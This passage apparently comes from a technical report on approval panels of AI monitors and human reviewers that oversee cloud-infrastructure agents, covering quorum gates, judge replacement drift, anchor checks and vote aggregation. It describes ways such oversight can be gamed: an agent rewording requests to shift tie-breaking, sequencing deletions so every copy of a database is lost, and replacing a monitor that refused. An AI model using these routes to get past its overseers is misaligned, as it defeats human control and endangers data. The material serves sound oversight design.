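*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) combines several of these ideas in an approval system for AI agents that manage cloud infrastructure. One of its examples resembles the backup panel's case. An agent has to free space on a backup volume and finds a folder called "active". It takes the name to mean that backups are still being written there, and deletes the database's only restore points.

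Their system handles a request in five steps:

1. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a signed record of what it read and which tools it used.
2. The system calculates a risk score between 0 and 1, which determines how many AI validators must judge the request and how much approval it needs.
3. It selects the validators from a *registry snapshot*, a frozen list that records each validator's model family, role, weight and public key.
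4. Each validator judges the request in isolation and signs its vote. The signature also covers its confidence, its reasons, its identity and role, digital fingerprints of the request and the evidence, and the current epoch number.
5. A gate checks the votes and carries out the change only if they meet the rule for approval.

The risk score is

R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU),

where U measures how incomplete the evidence is and η sets how much that matters. R₀ is the largest of three scores. One multiplies the share of the infrastructure affected by the level of privilege needed, and the others measure irreversibility and the sensitivity of the data. Taking the largest instead of the average means that an irreversible deletion counts as dangerous even if the data isn't sensitive. If R₀ is 0.8 and ηU is 0.25, for example, R is 0.85.

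In step 3, the software ranks the eligible validators by their weight in the relevant field, then by how much diversity they add and whether they fill a required role. It adds them to the panel one at a time, skipping any whose errors are too closely correlated with those of a validator already chosen. It breaks ties with a number calculated from the request and the epoch. Because nothing in this procedure is random, the gate can repeat it and reject votes from any other panel, which stops the software that collects the votes from choosing a more favorable one. An agent could still change the tie-breaking number by rewording its request slightly, but that matters only when validators tie.

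If the registry can't supply a suitable panel, the system rejects or escalates the request rather than using whichever validators are available. The approval rule, as defined, also requires a valid signature from every selected validator. Taken literally, this means one timeout can hold up a request.

He and Yu use "epoch" differently, to count changes to the infrastructure rather than to the panel. If two requests affect the same resources and the system carries out one of them, the votes on the other expire and validators have to judge it again. This is useful for the backup panel, because if somebody deletes the newer backups after the panel has approved deleting the old ones, the approval expires before the agent can use it. The system keeps separate counts for unrelated resources to avoid needless repeat votes.

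The registry snapshot records the panel's membership, but the signed vote doesn't specify the snapshot, the exact model version or the prompt. If a supplier changed the model behind a validator's identity, the signature would still be valid. A panel whose members often change should add all three to the record that each member signs.

### What the test compared

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 requests that they generated from templates, including some modelled on public incidents. They labelled 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous. They used 100 requests to set weights and thresholds and kept the other 400 for testing. The results below exclude the ambiguous cases.

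| Method | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent checks its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The test set had 120 unsafe requests, each judged five times, so 0.3% means two wrong approvals in 600 trials. The 95% interval is 0% to 0.8%. The typical delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk requests, which went to two validators, to 4.12 seconds for high-risk requests, which went to seven.

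The drop from 18.5% to 0.3% is less informative than it seems, because an agent that checks its own request is a weaker comparison than a single independent reviewer would have been. The panel of copies did no better than the self-check at catching unsafe requests, which fits other evidence that similar models share mistakes. When He and Yu removed the diversity requirements from their system, it approved 6.9% of unsafe requests. When they replaced specialised roles, such as database administrator or security auditor, with generic ones, it approved 14.8%. In a simulation where validators' errors were perfectly correlated, it approved 8.4%.

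He and Yu designed the system, wrote the requests and evaluated their own prototype. They labelled the requests with fixed rules and two of the authors checked the labels, so nobody independent confirmed which requests were unsafe. They also kept the models, prompts and thresholds the same throughout, so the test doesn't include a change of members, let alone one during an open case. If the gate used a newer registry snapshot than the one that selected the validators, it might select a different group and reject votes that were valid when cast.

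### Terms, resignations and removals for human members

Human reviewers also need rules for joining and leaving. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes how several technology companies have handled this. These boards advise on company policy or review selected decisions, so they work more slowly than a panel that approves an agent's actions, but they lose members in similar ways.

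Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, appoints members for three years and can renew each appointment twice. With the terms of its 22 members evenly staggered, about seven people would leave each year if nobody renewed, and two or three if everybody served nine years. If all the members started on the same day and nobody renewed, the whole board would leave at once.

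*Staggered terms*, which end on different dates, prevent this. Suppose a panel has six human reviewers with three-year terms. If two leave each year, four experienced members always remain. But replacing both on the same day would put eight people on the old and new lists combined, enough for two majorities of four with no members in common. Replacing one reviewer every six months would be safer, with each newcomer joining before the departing reviewer leaves. This argument for staggering is based on arithmetic rather than a comparison of real boards.

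An overlap period also gives the newcomer time to learn the work. Raft first adds new servers as non-voting members, so that they can copy the existing records before they count towards a majority. A new reviewer could likewise read settled cases and give practice verdicts for a few weeks, which would also let the operator check the newcomer's judgement. The departing reviewer should stay until the panel has settled the cases they have already voted on.

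Planned terms don't help if members leave together. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A rule requiring a majority of the old members to approve their successors would have needed six votes, and only two members remained. A panel therefore needs an agreed way to fill its seats when the old members can't. If the company appoints the new members, it can choose people who are less likely to object. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board is more independent if it appoints its later members itself, so company appointments should probably be a last resort.

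The first appointments matter too. Google closed its AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests against some of its members.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a board member require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and that nobody lose a seat over a decision they made. AI members need similar protection. If an operator can replace monitor C the day after it refuses a deletion and then restart the case, C's refusal only delays the deletion by a day.

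## Keeping the same standard when a judge is replaced

When a panel changes members, its standard can change even if it never contradicts itself. Suppose a newer model replaces monitor A on the backup panel. The gates may count the new model's votes correctly while it approves deletions that the old model would have refused. The operator has to find out how the two models differ, because some differences are easy to correct and others are impossible.

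### Three ways a new judge can differ

Suppose a monitor scores each request's safety from 0 to 10 and approves those that get 6 or more. The table shows the old monitor's scores for five requests and those of three possible replacements.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Shifted scores | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
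| Changed order | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Bunched scores | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | All |

The first replacement adds a point to every score, so request 2 now passes. The operator can *recalibrate* this monitor by raising its pass mark to 7, which restores all the old verdicts.

The second replacement approves request 1 and refuses request 4, the reverse of the old verdicts. No pass mark can restore the old verdicts, because request 1 now scores higher than request 4. The average score is still 6 and three of the five requests still pass, so the change doesn't show up in either figure. The operator also can't convert old scores into new ones. If a pending case still relies on an old score, the new monitor has to rescore it, or the operator has to keep the old monitor.

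The third replacement can barely tell the requests apart. With a pass mark of 6 it approves every request, and with 7 it approves only request 5. The operator should keep it off the panel.

Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish these three kinds of change in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They write a judge's score as

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b),

where each z is the judge's assessment of the case on one criterion, each w is the weight of that criterion, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. A new offset moves all the totals by the same amount. New weights can change the order of cases, and if g becomes nearly flat, the scores bunch together.

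Suppose the two criteria are whether the operator authorised an action and how easily someone could undo it. One request gets 4 for authorisation and 1 for reversibility, and another gets 2 and 4. With equal weights, the second request leads by 6 to 5. If a new judge doubles the weight of authorisation, the first leads by 9 to 8. Zhang and Yang prove that, if the cases are varied enough, an order-preserving conversion from old scores to new ones exists only when the weights keep the same proportions. Nobody can observe the individual assessments, so in practice one can tell from the scores what kind of change occurred, but not which weights changed.

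### What happened when researchers replaced judges

Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions from three model families: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Each model scored research proposals from a fixed set of 348, which came from machine-learning conference submissions and had ratings from human reviewers. The researchers froze the exact model versions and preregistered the main tests by recording the prompts, analysis code and criteria for each stage before any model scored that stage's proposals.

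The table shows the results for the main pool of proposals. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly none | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

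The change in Qwen was mostly a shift in its scores of about 0.3 SD, both on these proposals and on a separate set of anchor cases. Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed. Its new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third but 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, so its average score changed little.

The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific reasons for each one, and when the researchers asked it to list defects instead of giving a score, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. The problem was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model's scores did not bunch together when it reviewed computer code.

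Some of the changes in the top group were noise. When the old Mistral model scored the proposals a second time, 38% of its top group changed. In a separate comparison, Zhang and Yang estimated that replacing Mistral added about 14 percentage points to the changes that repeat runs alone would cause. The figures were 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma, so by this measure replacing Gemma was the most disruptive.

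Recalibration corrected average scores better than individual ones. For Qwen, a straight-line conversion based on 40 to 80 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about four fifths of the average shift. But for both Qwen and Gemma, even a conversion fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of case-by-case differences by less than 8%. For Qwen, this is partly because of noise that no conversion could remove, since only about a quarter of the variation in those differences recurred in a second run. For Gemma, about four fifths recurred, which is stronger evidence that the order of the proposals really changed.

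Giving the old and new judges the same background facts didn't bring their scores much closer either. It reduced the average gap by an estimated 0.06 SD, and packets of irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. But the background facts contained little about the proposals' defects, so better evidence might still help.

The study tested judges one at a time, so it doesn't show how often a panel's verdict would change, which also depends on the voting rule and the other members. If several members run on the same model, one update could change them all. The judges also scored only research proposals, which nobody had designed to deceive them.

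### Checking a new judge on anchor cases

Zhang and Yang propose a check that an operator can run before a new judge starts work. They put its cost at about 200 calls, roughly what it takes for both versions to score 48 anchor cases twice. It has five steps:

1. Choose anchors from the same kind of work as the live cases. Zhang and Yang used 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones.
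2. Have the old and new judges score every anchor more than once under the same prompt.
3. Look for bunching. Withhold the new judge if more than half its scores have the same value, or if its average scores for sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.3 SD apart.
4. Compare the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank all the cases identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. If τ between the two judges is lower than each judge's τ with its own repeat scores, rescore the cases or keep the old judge.
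5. Compare the verdicts at the pass mark. If more than 10% of anchors change sides, recalibrate the new judge.

The order of the steps matters because recalibrating a judge that can't tell cases apart is pointless.

The fourth step is probably too strict as written. All four replacements for which the researchers measured repeat scores on the anchors would fail it, including Qwen, whose change was mostly a shift. For Qwen, τ was 0.65 between versions, compared with 0.78 and 0.72 within them. An operator could instead fail a replacement only if τ drops by enough to change verdicts that matter.

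A change in ranking can also be an improvement. Of the six models in the study, the new Gemma version agreed best with human reviewers about which proposals were sound, with a correlation of 0.59 with their ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Anchors therefore need trusted labels as well as the old judge's scores. Without trusted labels, the operator may reject a better judge because it doesn't repeat the old judge's mistakes.

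Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried the rules for bunching and recalibration on two new pairs of models. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of anchors changed sides, so the rules called for recalibration. The anchors had badly underestimated the problem, since 33% of a pool of 220 proposals changed sides, but recalibration reduced this to 19%. The rules also called for recalibration for the second pair, from DeepSeek, but nobody tested the result on a larger pool.

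A study of essay marking suggests how many anchors an operator needs. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score rose by 45 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 points with Sonnet 4.6. Comparing old and new scores on 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

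Sunkavalli's results also show that correcting a judge's average score can reduce total errors while making wrongful passes more common. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against human markers. After Sunkavalli corrected the judge's average score using 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The operator of a panel that guards backups should therefore choose the new pass mark by counting both kinds of error on labelled anchors, giving more weight to wrongful approvals.

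If a monitor only votes to approve or refuse, the operator can see which anchors' verdicts changed but has no score to recalibrate. Recording a score with each vote is therefore useful, even if the panel counts only the votes.

### Detecting a change nobody announced

An operator can check a new judge only after learning that the old one has been replaced. When a supplier changes a model without changing its name, as DeepSeek did with deepseek-flash, the first sign may be a rise in refusals, which also happens when agents start making riskier requests.

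Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes a change in the judge from a shift toward riskier requests by mixing anchor cases in with the live ones. The current judge scores the anchors repeatedly, and software compares its scores with fixed human labels. Riskier requests can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's anchor scores move away from the labels, the judge has changed.

Random variation will cause some movement, so the operator needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Testing for a significant difference after every anchor is a poor rule, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. When Li tried this with a standard test at the 5% level, it raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

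Li instead uses a running evidence score, which works like a gambler's winnings. In simplified form, the software starts with S = 1 and updates the score after each anchor:

S becomes S × (1 + c × d).

Here d is the judge's score minus the human label, minus the usual difference between the two. The stake c is how much the software bets that the judge has become more lenient. The software must choose c before it receives the new score and keep it small enough that S can never fall below zero. To test whether the judge has become stricter, the software keeps a second version of S with a minus sign in front of c × d.

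If the judge hasn't changed, d averages zero, so the bets are fair and the expected value of S stays at 1. If the judge has become more lenient, d is usually positive and S tends to grow. For example, if a judge scored every anchor 0.1 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 and the stake were 1, S would grow by 10% with each anchor and pass 20 after 32 anchors. Detection usually takes longer because real scores vary and the software has to estimate a good stake from earlier anchors.

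Raising an alarm when S reaches 20 limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%, no matter how long the stream runs or how often anyone checks it. This is Ville's inequality. To see why it holds, suppose there are 1,000 streams in which the judge never changes. Each starts with a score of 1, and the software freezes a score as soon as it reaches 20. The bets are fair, so the expected total stays at 1,000. If more than 50 streams were expected to reach 20, the expected total would exceed 1,000, because the other streams' scores can't be negative. The expected number of false alarms is therefore at most 50 in 1,000.

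Monitoring for both leniency and strictness under the same 5% limit raises the alarm threshold for each to S = 40. With five monitors run in both directions and a 5% limit for the whole panel, the threshold is 200. Li used a 10% limit and tracked up to five aspects of quality in both directions, which gives a threshold of 100.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 cases in which the judge changed after case 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt. The table shows the results with 200 anchors and one anchor call for every five live cases.

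| Change | Material | Change detected | Median live cases before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Assistant replies | 97% | 498 |
| New model | Summaries | 83% | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | Assistant replies | 97% | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | 100% | 205 |

The method raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. With only 50 anchors and one call for every 20 live cases, it detected the new model in 7% of runs.

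With one anchor for every five cases, a monitor that judges every request needs 20% more calls. A delay of 498 cases means about 100 anchor calls. On a panel that handles 200 requests a day, the changed monitor would vote for about two and a half days before the alarm. The operator can then suspend the monitor and use the anchor check to find out what kind of change occurred.

Li also ran a separate alarm for falling product quality, which relied on the same judge. A stricter judge could set off this alarm by mistake, so the alarm was attributed to the judge if the anchor alarm came first or followed within a set window of cases. With 200 anchors and a window of 300 cases, this rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies after the stricter prompt. The anchor alarm has to be fast enough for this rule to work. In a test with an artificial shift,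 only 50 anchors and a window of 50 cases, the rule pointed to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

The 5% limit depends on knowing exactly how much the judge usually differs from the human labels. In Li's experiments this difference was exact because the software reused stored scores, but a live model can score the same case differently each time. A single pass over the anchors then gives only an estimate, and even a tiny error in that estimate could set off the alarm over a long enough stream. The operator can score each anchor several times at the start and ignore differences below a small margin. Li's quality alarm has such a margin, set at 0.05.

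The method also tracks only average differences, so it could miss the second replacement monitor in the five-request example, whose average score stayed at 6. An operator could run another evidence score on the size of each difference, regardless of direction. If the old monitor's scores served as labels, that replacement would be off by an average of 1.6 points, even though its errors cancel out. The same argument about fair bets applies, as long as the operator knows the usual size of the differences.

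### Separating a judge's severity from the difficulty of its cases

Human reviewers can't rescore 200 anchors every week, and they often judge different cases. If one reviewer approves 60% of requests in spring and her successor approves 60% in autumn, their standards may be the same, or the successor may be stricter but receive safer requests. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) describes the same problem in medical exams, where strict examiners with strong students can give the same marks as lenient examiners with weak students.

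A *many-facet Rasch model* estimates the quality of each case and the severity of each judge together. In the simplest version, with votes to approve or refuse,

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − α,

where P is the probability that the judge approves, θ is the quality of the case and α is the judge's severity. A judge with a severity of 0 approves a request of quality 1 with a probability of 73%. A judge with a severity of 1.5 approves the same request with a probability of 38%. For judges who give ratings, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version that also subtracts a term for how hard it is to score well on each criterion and another for each step up the scale.

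The model can compare two judges only if something links their cases. If the spring requests were all one unit better than the model had estimated and the spring reviewer were one unit stricter, the two changes would cancel out and every probability would stay the same. Her approval rate therefore can't show which pair of estimates is right.

Shared cases solve this. Suppose the departing reviewer and her successor judge the same request independently. The probability that only the old reviewer approves it, divided by the probability that only the new one does, is

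e^(θ − α_old) / e^(θ − α_new) = e^(α_new − α_old).

When both reviewers judge the same requests, the quality of each request cancels out of the comparison. If they share 100 requests, and the old reviewer alone approves 30 while the new reviewer alone approves 10, the new reviewer's severity is higher by ln(30/10), or 1.1 log-odds. If the old reviewer would approve a request 75% of the time, the new reviewer would approve it 50% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in severity runs from about 0.4 to 1.8. With only 10 shared requests in the same proportions, it would run from −1.2 to 3.4, so the new reviewer could be either stricter or more lenient.

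The successor can judge stored requests without seeing the earlier votes, so the departing reviewer doesn't need to be present. An AI monitor can also link two reviewers who share no cases, if it judged both reviewers' cases and didn't change in between.

Judges need to score enough cases in common for their marks to be adjusted reliably. In *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022), examiners in separate groups marked their own medical students and then up to four shared videos of other students. The researchers used the videos to adjust 113 students' marks for the severity of their examiners. When they used three videos per examiner instead of four, the adjustments had a typical correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. The correlation fell to 0.85 with two videos and to only 0.52 with one. The choice of videos also mattered, since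 adjustments based on two different pairs of videos had a typical correlation of only 0.58.

Those figures measure the stability of the adjustments, not their accuracy. Yeates and McCray tested accuracy in a simulation where they knew each student's true mark. When one school's examiners were much more severe than the other's, adjustment removed up to 71% of the error. When the schools had the same standard on average, it barely helped and sometimes made the marks less accurate. An operator should therefore adjust for a new reviewer's severity only when the estimated difference is clearly larger than its uncertainty.

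The same model can put people and AI judges on one scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 70 social media comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings for hate speech. They fixed the comments' scores at the values implied by the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to need stronger evidence before they called a comment hateful. An oversight panel could likewise use old cases with many human votes to compare a new monitor's severity with that of the other reviewers.

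However, a single severity figure can't represent every kind of change. The new Gemma model was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so any single figure would be wrong for both. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the standard model also assumes all raters are equally consistent, and describes versions that relax this assumption or let severity change over time. These versions have more parameters to estimate, so a small panel would probably need more shared cases to use them.

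### When anchor cases mislead

Anchors can become outdated. Suppose the company extends its retention period for backups from 90 days to 180. An anchor in which a monitor correctly approved deleting a 100-day-old backup now has the wrong label, and a monitor that follows the new policy appears to have become stricter. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. Whenever the rubric changes, the operator should also relabel them and start a new evidence score.

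Replacing every anchor at once could hide a change in the judge. If a supplier altered the model last week and the operator measures its usual scores on a new set of anchors today, the altered model becomes the reference. Replacing a few anchors at a time avoids this, because the operator can still compare the judge's scores on the remaining ones with its earlier scores. The operator should also keep the old judge's repeat scores on file, since a supplier may withdraw a model without much warning. During Sunkavalli's study, one of the 12 judges became unavailable before it could mark the English essays.

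Anchors can also leak into a model's training data, especially if the operator sends them to the supplier hundreds of times. A model that has memorised the right answers could pass every check while its standard on live cases changes. In the study by Zhang and Yang, the new Qwen model identified 29% of the proposals it was asked about, and the old one identified 12%. The two versions' scores differed more on proposals that a model recognised, but these were also older and better, so recognition may not have been the cause. Qwen also became more lenient on proposals from 2026, which were too recent to be in its training data, so leaked proposals can't explain the whole shift.

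Sunkavalli looked for leaks by giving each model the first 150 words of an essay and checking whether it could reproduce the rest. He found no signs of memorisation in any of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection he tested, but he considers the test weak. A better safeguard is to add newly labelled cases regularly and compare the judge's results on new and old anchors. If the judge does well only on the old ones, it may have memorised them.

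The most serious objection is that anchors may not resemble live cases, and the evidence for it is strong. On the anchors, Gemma's change looked almost three times as large as on the main pool, while the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 looked too small. Shifts also varied by subject, with Qwen becoming clearly more lenient on research proposals but showing no detectable shift on computer code. An operator who checks a new monitor only on file deletions therefore learns little about how it will judge payments.

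Poorly chosen anchors can make recalibration harmful. The old Gemma model scored all 48 anchors between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to show how its lower scores should convert. When Zhang and Yang applied a conversion based on some of these anchors to other proposals, the average gap between the two versions grew from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD.

Anchors should therefore cover the full range of scores and every important type of request, including the rare dangerous ones. The operator can also have the old and new judges score a random sample of recent live cases. Even without trusted labels, this sample shows how many real verdicts would change, and people can then examine the cases where the judges disagree.

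## Keeping verdicts consistent with earlier verdicts

Anchor cases can show whether a member's standard has changed. But a panel can contradict itself even when every member keeps the same standard and reasons correctly, because its way of counting votes can produce contradictions.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose that, under the rubric, a panel must refuse any deletion that is both irreversible and unauthorised, and approve any other. Three members judge the same request.

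| | Irreversible? | Unauthorised? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member applies the rule correctly, but the majority's answers break it. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the *discursive dilemma*. The inconsistency can also build up over months. A panel might decide in March that deleting a certain kind of backup is irreversible, in June that "free some space" doesn't authorise deletions, and in September that an agent with only that instruction may delete such a backup.

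Majority voting is not the only method with this problem, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved. Their theorem covers any group that judges at least two separate claims and also whether both are true. They want the group's answers to be:

- *complete*, so that for every claim the group accepts either the claim or its opposite;
- *consistent*, so that it never accepts both;
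- *deductively closed*, so that it accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

They also set three conditions for the method of combining votes:

- *Universal domain*: the method works for every possible combination of votes, as long as each member's own answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member cast which vote.
- *Systematicity*: the method treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same votes get the same answer.

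No method meets all six conditions. The example proves this for three members. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of votes for a claim matters. "Irreversible", "unauthorised" and "don't refuse" each have two votes. If two votes are enough, the panel accepts all three and contradicts itself. If not, the panel rejects "don't refuse" and must accept "refuse" to be complete. It must then accept that the deletion is irreversible, because that follows from refusing. But the panel has also rejected "irreversible", because it has only two votes.

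The problem disappears if members differ only in how strict they are. List and Pettit describe a result for groups whose members can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is always in the majority, so the majority's answers are as consistent as that member's. But an operator can't count on votes falling into this pattern, and members 1, 2 and 3 can't be lined up this way. The operator could also let one person decide whenever the majorities conflict, which gives up anonymity.

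### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

Under a *premise-based* rule, the panel votes on whether the deletion is irreversible and whether it is unauthorised, then works out the verdict from the results. In the example, the panel refuses the deletion. Under a *conclusion-based* rule, members vote only on the verdict, and the panel approves the deletion.

The premise-based rule gives up systematicity, because the panel ignores its members' votes on the verdict. It can even overrule a unanimous vote. Suppose the rubric adds a third condition for refusal, that the data must be in current use. If each member thinks a different one of the three conditions is false, all three want to approve. But each condition has a majority of two to one, so the panel refuses. Members also have to agree on which questions are premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's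 conclusion.

The conclusion-based rule leaves the panel without a joint position on the reasons. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that a conclusion alone may be enough in law but not for groups that need an answer to every question. When an oversight panel gives no joint reasons, an agent whose request fails doesn't learn what to fix, and the next panel doesn't learn which consideration was decisive.

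The two rules also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of three members is right about each condition 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. The table shows how often the panel reaches the right verdict.

| The deletion is | Right verdict | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible and unauthorised | Refuse | 80% | 70% |
| Only one of these | Approve | 91% | 93% |
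| Neither | Approve | 99% | 99.5% |

For this rubric, voting on the premises catches more bad deletions and blocks slightly more good ones. The advantage reverses if the rubric requires refusal when a deletion is irreversible *or* unauthorised. If one member sees only the first problem, another sees only the second and the third sees neither, each problem gets one vote out of three, so the premise-based panel approves a deletion that two members would refuse. An operator should therefore check whether the rubric joins its conditions with "and" or "or" before choosing what the members vote on.

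### Letting earlier answers bind later ones

A panel can also take questions one at a time and follow the majority on each unless an earlier answer settles it. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this a priority-to-the-past process and suggests that decisions based on precedent may be an example. The panel's answers never contradict each other, but they can depend on the order of the questions.

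If the three members first vote on whether the deletion is irreversible and then on whether it is unauthorised, the panel has to refuse. If they find the deletion irreversible and vote next on whether to refuse, they decide not to. The panel must then conclude that the deletion was authorised, although two of its three members think it wasn't. List proves that if a method of counting votes treats members equally and always gives an answer, some sets of votes will produce this problem. Whoever chooses the order can therefore influence the outcome, and on an oversight panel that may be the agent, because it decides when to submit each request.

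Earlier verdicts can also commit a panel to an outcome that every member opposes. Suppose a company has three copies of a database, and all three panel members believe that at least one must remain. Each wants to keep a different copy and would let the agent delete the other two. If the agent asks to delete the copies one at a time, every request passes by two votes to one, and no copy is left. If the panel had first adopted the rule that at least one copy must remain, it would have approved the first two deletions and refused the third.

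*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) shows when this can happen to a group with fixed membership. Some order of questions can overrule a unanimous view if there is a set of four or more answers that are inconsistent together, but consistent if any one is removed. The database example has four such answers, the three deletions and the requirement to keep a copy. If every such set has at most three answers, no order can overrule a unanimous view. At most two earlier majority verdicts can then combine to force an answer, and any two majorities of the same voters share a member, who accepted both verdicts and so must accept the answer that follows from them.

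That protection depends on the membership staying the same. If Monday's panel finds a deletion irreversible and Tuesday's finds it unauthorised, Wednesday's panel has to refuse it even if all its members believe the operator authorised it. Nehring and colleagues also show that, for some kinds of linked question, no order of deciding them always respects unanimous views. Deciding general limits before individual requests is still sensible for a panel that guards backups, because otherwise the agent could use up a limit before anyone has voted on it.

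### Choosing the closest consistent answers

A *distance-based* rule considers every consistent set of answers and picks the one closest to the votes. In the usual version, which *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) also calls the Kemeny rule, the distance between two sets is the number of questions on which they differ. For the three members in the example, the total distances are:

| Irreversible? | Unauthorised? | Refuse? | Total distance from the votes |
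|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| No | No | No | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |

Three sets tie, one for refusal and two for approval, so the panel needs a tie-breaking rule. If two more members join, one voting like member 2 and one like member 3, the two approving sets each have a distance of 6 and the refusing set has 8. The panel then approves the deletion but still can't decide whether it was reversible or authorised.

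This rule doesn't depend on the order of questions, but it violates systematicity, because votes on one question can change the answer to another. It also undermines finality, because when a new question arrives, the closest consistent set may change an answer the panel settled last month. If the panel treats settled verdicts as fixed, the outcome again depends on the order of questions.

### Why supermajorities stop working when members change

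A panel can avoid contradictions by giving up completeness instead. According to List and Pettit, the claims that pass on k linked questions can't contradict each other if each claim needs acceptance from more than (k − 1)/k of the members. For the three claims "irreversible", "unauthorised" and "don't refuse", that means more than two thirds of the members.

On a panel of nine, each claim then needs seven votes. If all three claims passed, at most two members would have rejected each one, so at most six would have rejected at least one. So at least three members would have accepted all three claims, which no consistent member can do.

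However, requiring more than two thirds leaves many questions unanswered. On a panel of three, it means all three members must accept a claim, so none of the claims in the example passes and the panel has to fall back on a default.

The guarantee also assumes that the same people vote on every claim. Suppose three separate panels of nine each consider one claim, and each panel is unanimous. The first finds that the deletion is irreversible, the second finds that it is unauthorised, and the third votes not to refuse it. No member has contradicted themselves, because nobody voted on more than one claim. Raising the threshold can't help, since every vote was already unanimous.

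If some members vote on every claim, the guarantee can survive. Let c be the number of members who vote on all k claims, on panels of n members where q votes are needed. At most n − q members fail to support each claim that passes. The claims therefore can't all pass if

k(n − q) < c.

With nine members, seven required votes and three claims, the left side is 6, so at least seven members have to vote on all three claims. The operator could replace one member between consecutive votes and keep the guarantee. With one more replacement, only six members vote on all three claims. Each claim can then pass with a different two of those six opposed, so the panel can contradict itself. If the panel required eight votes, it would be enough for four members to vote on all three claims.

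Those members also have to keep the same views throughout. Epstein's experiment with AI judges suggests they may not, because the same model often changed its ruling when it judged the same action again.

### When an earlier case settles a new one

A panel with changing members can instead treat its earlier verdicts as precedents, but it must then work out which new cases an old verdict covers. The philosopher John Horty proposed two models of precedent that researchers in AI and law still use. Both describe a case by its *factors*, the facts that count for or against a verdict.

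In the *result model*, an earlier verdict binds the panel if the new case is at least as strong for the same verdict. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) gives a formal version. Let s be the factors in a case that ended in refusal, s′ those in the new case, R all possible factors for refusal and A all possible factors for approval. The panel must refuse the new request if

s ∩ R ⊆ s′ ∩ R and s′ ∩ A ⊆ s ∩ A.

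In words, the new case has every factor for refusal that the old one had, and no factor for approval that the old one lacked. The table applies this test to four deletion requests.

| Request | Factors for refusal | Factors for approval | Verdict |
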